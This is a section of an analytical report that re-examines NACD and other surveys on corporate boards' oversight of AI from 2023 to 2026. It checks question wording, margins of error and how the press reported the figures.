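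## The 2026 survey and what the changes since 2023 show

The 2026 public company survey had no separate AI topic, and NACD has published only one AI result from it. In its human capital analysis, NACD reported that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other emerging technologies and the related workforce changes would affect the company's talent strategy, capabilities and readiness to carry out its plans. NACD did not publish the exact percentage or the number of answers.

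In 2025, 53 percent of respondents said their board had asked management how AI could affect workforce needs. A director can ask that question in a minute, while a review requires management to prepare something and the board to consider it. Many boards could have asked the question without conducting a review, so the lower 2026 figure does not necessarily show a decline. Most boards also lacked a forward view of talent before AI became prominent. In 2023, NACD found that 44 percent had received a forward-looking talent assessment from management in the previous 12 months.

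NACD's public takeaways on the other two 2026 topics do not mention AI, but they point to a weakness already visible in 2025, when only 6 percent of respondents said their board had set metrics for management's reports on AI. On strategy, NACD said the key barrier to overseeing execution was the metrics that boards focus on. On risk, it described gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. It also advised boards to ask for workforce reports that cover capability gaps, reskilling needs and future leaders as well as headcount and turnover.

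In the 2026 private company survey, NACD said that boards regularly discussed AI's effects on the workforce but that many acknowledged significant gaps in their oversight of workforce changes. It gave no percentages for these findings either. NACD had earlier reported that 62 percent of private company boards had asked management about AI and workforce needs by 2025, up from 47 percent in 2023. The margin of error for that rise of about 15 points is about 14 points, assuming that all 218 respondents in 2023 answered the question.

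### AI on the next quarter's agenda

In a separate quarterly survey, NACD asks members to choose up to five top business issues on their board's agenda for the coming quarter. Sikora (2026) reported in *NACD Quarterly Survey* that 65 percent of 132 public company respondents chose AI in June 2026, up from 27 percent in the first quarter of 2025. AI ranked first on its own among public companies for the first time.

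The two questions match, but NACD (2025) originally published a figure of 32 percent for March 2025, from 299 respondents, so the 27 percent must cover only those from public companies. NACD's March 2025 article does not mention a five-issue limit, but its percentages add up to 415, or about four issues per person, which is consistent with such a limit. Sikora (2025), in *NACD Quarterly Survey, Q3 2025*, also described the March answers as top-five choices.

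| Survey | All respondents choosing AI | Public company respondents choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 32.4% | 27% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 39.0% | Not published |
| September 2025 | 49.5% | Not published |
| March 2026 | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| June 2026 | 68.3% | 65.2% |

Sikora (2026) named AI and the economy as the two leading issues for December 2025 but gave no percentages in the text. The rise over the whole period is far too large to be due to chance. It is 36 points among all respondents, with a margin of error of about 8 points. For public companies it is 38 points, and the margin would be about 12 points even if only 100 of the 299 respondents in March 2025 had answered for public companies.

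Because each respondent has only five choices, more of them can choose AI when other issues concern them less. In March 2025, as the new US administration introduced tariffs, 75 percent of all respondents chose shifting economic conditions and 41 percent chose political risk. By June 2026 those figures had fallen to 50 and 18 percent. Some directors may have chosen AI only because they had become less concerned about tariffs.

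Sikora also links the June result to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model that specializes in finding software security flaws. Respondents' comments support this, and one named Mythos. The percentages are weaker evidence because AI had already reached 54 percent among 108 public company respondents in Sikora's *NACD Quarterly Survey* (2026) for March, and the 11-point rise to June is within the margin of error of about 12 points. Cybersecurity's rise from 38 to 43 percent is also within the margin.

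The comments also make the answers harder to interpret, because a director worried about criminals using AI could choose "artificial intelligence" even if the board paid no attention to the company's own systems. The question is also about the next quarter's agenda, so directors were reporting what they expected their boards to discuss rather than what their boards had discussed.

The results of NACD's spring 2025 surveys depend heavily on the question asked. In March, 27 percent of public company respondents put AI among their board's top five issues. In May and early June, 62 percent of respondents to the annual survey said their board had set aside time for AI. Both figures can be right, because a board can set aside time for a subject that is not among its top five issues.

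### Did routine discussion more than double?

In its July 2025 press release, NACD said AI was a routine topic for over 60 percent of boards, "more than double the number from 2023". The release doesn't include the 2023 number, but the only published figure that fits is the 28 percent who said AI featured regularly in board conversations.

The first thing to check is whether the difference could be due to chance. In 2023, 73 of 263 respondents said yes, and in 2025, 91 of 146 ticked the item on full-board agenda time, according to NACD's *Data Pack* (2025). The difference is 35 percentage points. The margin of error for a difference between two independent samples is:

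1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.278 × 0.722/263 + 0.623 × 0.377/146), or about 9.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 44 points. Counting the 17 people who skipped the 2025 question as having done nothing would reduce the difference to 28 points, which is still well outside the margin and too large for chance alone to explain.

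The change in wording could explain much of the increase. In 2023, NACD asked whether AI "features regularly" in board conversations. In 2025, it asked whether the board had set aside agenda time for AI, and a board could answer yes after a single session. If 28 of 100 boards discussed AI every quarter, 34 had held one session on it and 38 had never discussed it, the 2023 question would give 28 percent and the 2025 question would give 62 percent, without any change in what the boards did.

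NACD's analysis of the private company results uses both wordings in one sentence, comparing the 62 percent who set aside agenda time with the 23 percent who said AI featured regularly, so a careful reader can see the mismatch. The press release replaces both wordings with "routine topic", which hides the mismatch. For public companies, NACD called the change a "significant increase in the level of engagement".

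Deloitte's survey of company secretaries and in-house lawyers is a better test because its 2023 and 2025 editions both covered how often AI was on the agenda. According to Deloitte's *Board oversight of AI trends* (2025), the share reporting that AI had never been on a board or committee agenda fell from 44 percent of 73 respondents in 2023 to 9 percent of 56 in 2025. The margin of error on that 35-point fall is about 14 points, so the increase in discussion is real.

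As many as 56 percent of boards in Deloitte's 2023 sample had discussed AI at least once, either as a full board or in committee. If NACD had used its 2025 wording in 2023, it would probably have found well over 28 percent. On Deloitte's measure, the share of boards with any discussion rose from 56 to 91 percent, a large increase but less than a doubling.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Deloitte's respondents who reported ad hoc board discussion of AI rose from 37 to 59 percent. The share who said AI was on the agenda quarterly or at every regular meeting went from 7 percent to at most 18 percent, an upper limit because some respondents may have chosen both options. The difference between the two years in regular discussion is about the size of its margin of error. Most boards that took up AI in this period therefore seem to have done so when something prompted them.

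Later and broader surveys also find that only a minority of boards discuss AI at every meeting. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a press release from the consulting firm Protiviti, reports 26 percent worldwide. In *Governance of AI*, Marks, Abrash and Probst report 17 percent from a survey of board members and executives for Deloitte's global organization. Neither figure can replace the missing NACD one, because "every meeting" is a stricter test than "regularly". Still, they make it hard to accept that 60 percent of boards routinely discussed AI in mid-2025.

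### Committees and the assignment of oversight

NACD's committee figures could give the impression that technology committees' role in AI oversight was shrinking. In 2023, 11 percent of respondents said that a technology committee had most of the AI oversight tasks. In 2025, 6 percent said the board had established a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI.

The 11 percent and 6 percent figures measure different things. A board that gave AI to an existing technology committee would count toward the 11 percent but not necessarily toward the 6 percent, and the 2023 figure leaves out the many people who skipped the question. Even if the questions had been identical, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

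NACD has not published later results for its 2023 question about who has most of the oversight tasks, so its data don't show whether the 70 percent figure for the full board has changed. In 2023, Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance asked where primary oversight lay, and Deloitte published answers to the same question in 2025. The table leaves out "other" and "don't know" answers.

| Where primary oversight of AI lay | 2023 (n=75) | 2025 (n=60) |
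|---|---|---|
| No one had express responsibility | 29% | 23% |
| Audit committee | 16% | 22% |
| Full board only | 8% | 20% |
| Risk committee | 7% | 13% |
| Technology committee | 5% | 8% |
| Board not yet discussing AI | 19% | 5% |

The combined share for the full board and the three committees rose from 36 to 63 percent, well beyond the margin of error of about 16 points. None of the three committees gained enough on its own to rule out chance. The technology committee figures represent four respondents in 2023 and five in 2025, so they don't indicate a decline.

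Larger companies seem more likely to have made someone responsible for AI. In 2025, 16 percent of companies worth over $10 billion had no one expressly responsible for it, compared with 38 percent of mid-size companies, though both groups in the sample were small. NACD's sample has shifted toward larger companies, so a later survey could find more formal oversight simply because more large companies answered.

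Company filings show a sharper rise. Niemann found that 40 percent of Fortune 100 companies disclosed giving AI oversight to a board committee in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2024. The share that cited AI as part of the board's oversight of risk rose from 16 to 48 percent. Filings don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but these disclosures are voluntary. A company whose audit committee had overseen AI since 2023 might have first mentioned it in 2025, perhaps because other companies had begun to. The increase therefore includes both new assignments and existing ones disclosed for the first time. The figures cover only the very largest companies.

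### What directors know about AI

NACD's published questions on knowledge and skill have changed subject each time, and so has the group whose knowledge respondents were judging.

| Survey | Whose knowledge or skill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Management | AI | 10% said very or extremely proficient |
| 2024 | Fellow directors | What transformative technologies mean for growth strategy | 28% very or extremely confident |
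| 2024 | The respondent | The same | 40% very or extremely confident |
| 2025 | No one's (importance only) | Effective oversight of AI | 26% chose director education and expertise as most critical |
| Late 2025, Governance Outlook | The whole board | Supporting the company's growth | One-third strongly confident |

Directors did not rate their own knowledge of AI in any of these questions. The 2024 self-rating is the closest, but a director who was confident about cloud computing or automation could have given a high rating while knowing little about AI. The figures of 10, 28 and 33 percent in the table describe executives' skill with AI, colleagues' grasp of technology and the board's fitness to support growth, respectively, so they don't show steady improvement.

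The last result comes from a survey of NACD members in late October and early November 2025. *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution* (van der Oord and Sikora, 2025) reported that just over half of respondents thought their board "probably" had the right collective skills and experience, and 14 percent thought it probably or definitely did not. NACD's press release described the 14 percent as concerned that their boards lacked the capabilities needed for the year ahead, a broader concern than supporting growth.

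In the same survey, 76 percent of 363 respondents said investment in AI would definitely or probably be part of their company's growth strategy for 2026. A director judging whether the board could support that strategy may therefore have had AI in mind, but could equally have been thinking of acquisitions or experience in a particular market. Most respondents reported only slight or moderate success in using AI to make operations more efficient. Van der Oord and Sikora report that few companies had made significant revenue gains from it. These answers show how well companies use AI rather than how well boards oversee it, since a project can disappoint even when the board is well informed.

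NACD's 2025 result on education shows only what directors considered important. Together, the surveys show that directors value knowledge of AI and had a low opinion of management's proficiency in 2023, but not whether directors know more about AI than they did in 2023.

Marks and colleagues come closer to measuring such a change. In their survey, 66 percent said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79 percent in the previous edition. A fall of 13 points would exceed the margin of error if each edition had about 90 respondents or more. About half said their organization provided basic AI education to the board, up 8 points, and 59 percent of individual board members had tried to learn more on their own. The respondents included executives as well as directors, and the survey recorded their ratings of the board's knowledge, not test results. If directors'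 standard for adequate knowledge rises as the technology advances, a board could learn a good deal and still rate itself poorly.

The accounting firm PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) found growing dissatisfaction with fellow directors' expertise. Among the roughly 300 respondents each year who thought at least one colleague should be replaced, 39 percent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 percent in 2025. The increase is well outside the margin of error, but the answer covers expertise of every kind, not just AI. PwC calls AI the leading capability challenge for boards, yet only 27 percent of directors rated specialized expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, as very important in choosing their next board member, compared with 81 percent for fit with the board's culture.

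Descriptions of directors in company filings have changed faster. Niemann found that 44 percent of Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI in describing directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Most of the companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. Some of those directors may have taken a course or led an AI project during the year, but in other cases the company may just have rewritten the biography. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics.

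### Press coverage in 2026

Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* gave readers most of what they needed to judge the June 2026 quarterly result by reporting the number of respondents (132), the survey dates and the five-issue format. Like NACD's own article before it, it compared the result with 27 percent in early 2025 without noting that this figure covered only public companies. A reader who looked up the original March 2025 results would find 32 percent and might think one of the figures was wrong.

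Axios was less careful in April 2026. Crediting a report from NACD, it said that only 17 percent had established an AI education plan for directors and 6 percent had a dedicated committee to oversee AI, but it didn't give the survey year, the number of respondents or the type of company. The article was about how quickly AI was changing companies, yet the answers were from May and early June 2025, more than ten months earlier.

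Axios seems to have taken its 6 percent from the public company table, since the pooled figure for committees is 8 percent. Its 17 percent is then probably 17.8 with the decimal dropped, a trivial difference. The change in wording matters more. NACD asked whether boards had established a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI. Axios reported this as having a dedicated committee, which could lead readers to think that committees on the other 94 percent of boards had no role in AI. In the same survey, 49 percent of respondents said committees had set aside time for AI.

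Axios also credited the consulting firm McKinsey with a survey in which 66 percent of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI and nearly one in three said AI was not on their agenda. Marks and colleagues reported the same 66 percent in the same words, and reported that 31 percent did not have AI on the agenda, so the figures appear to be Deloitte's.
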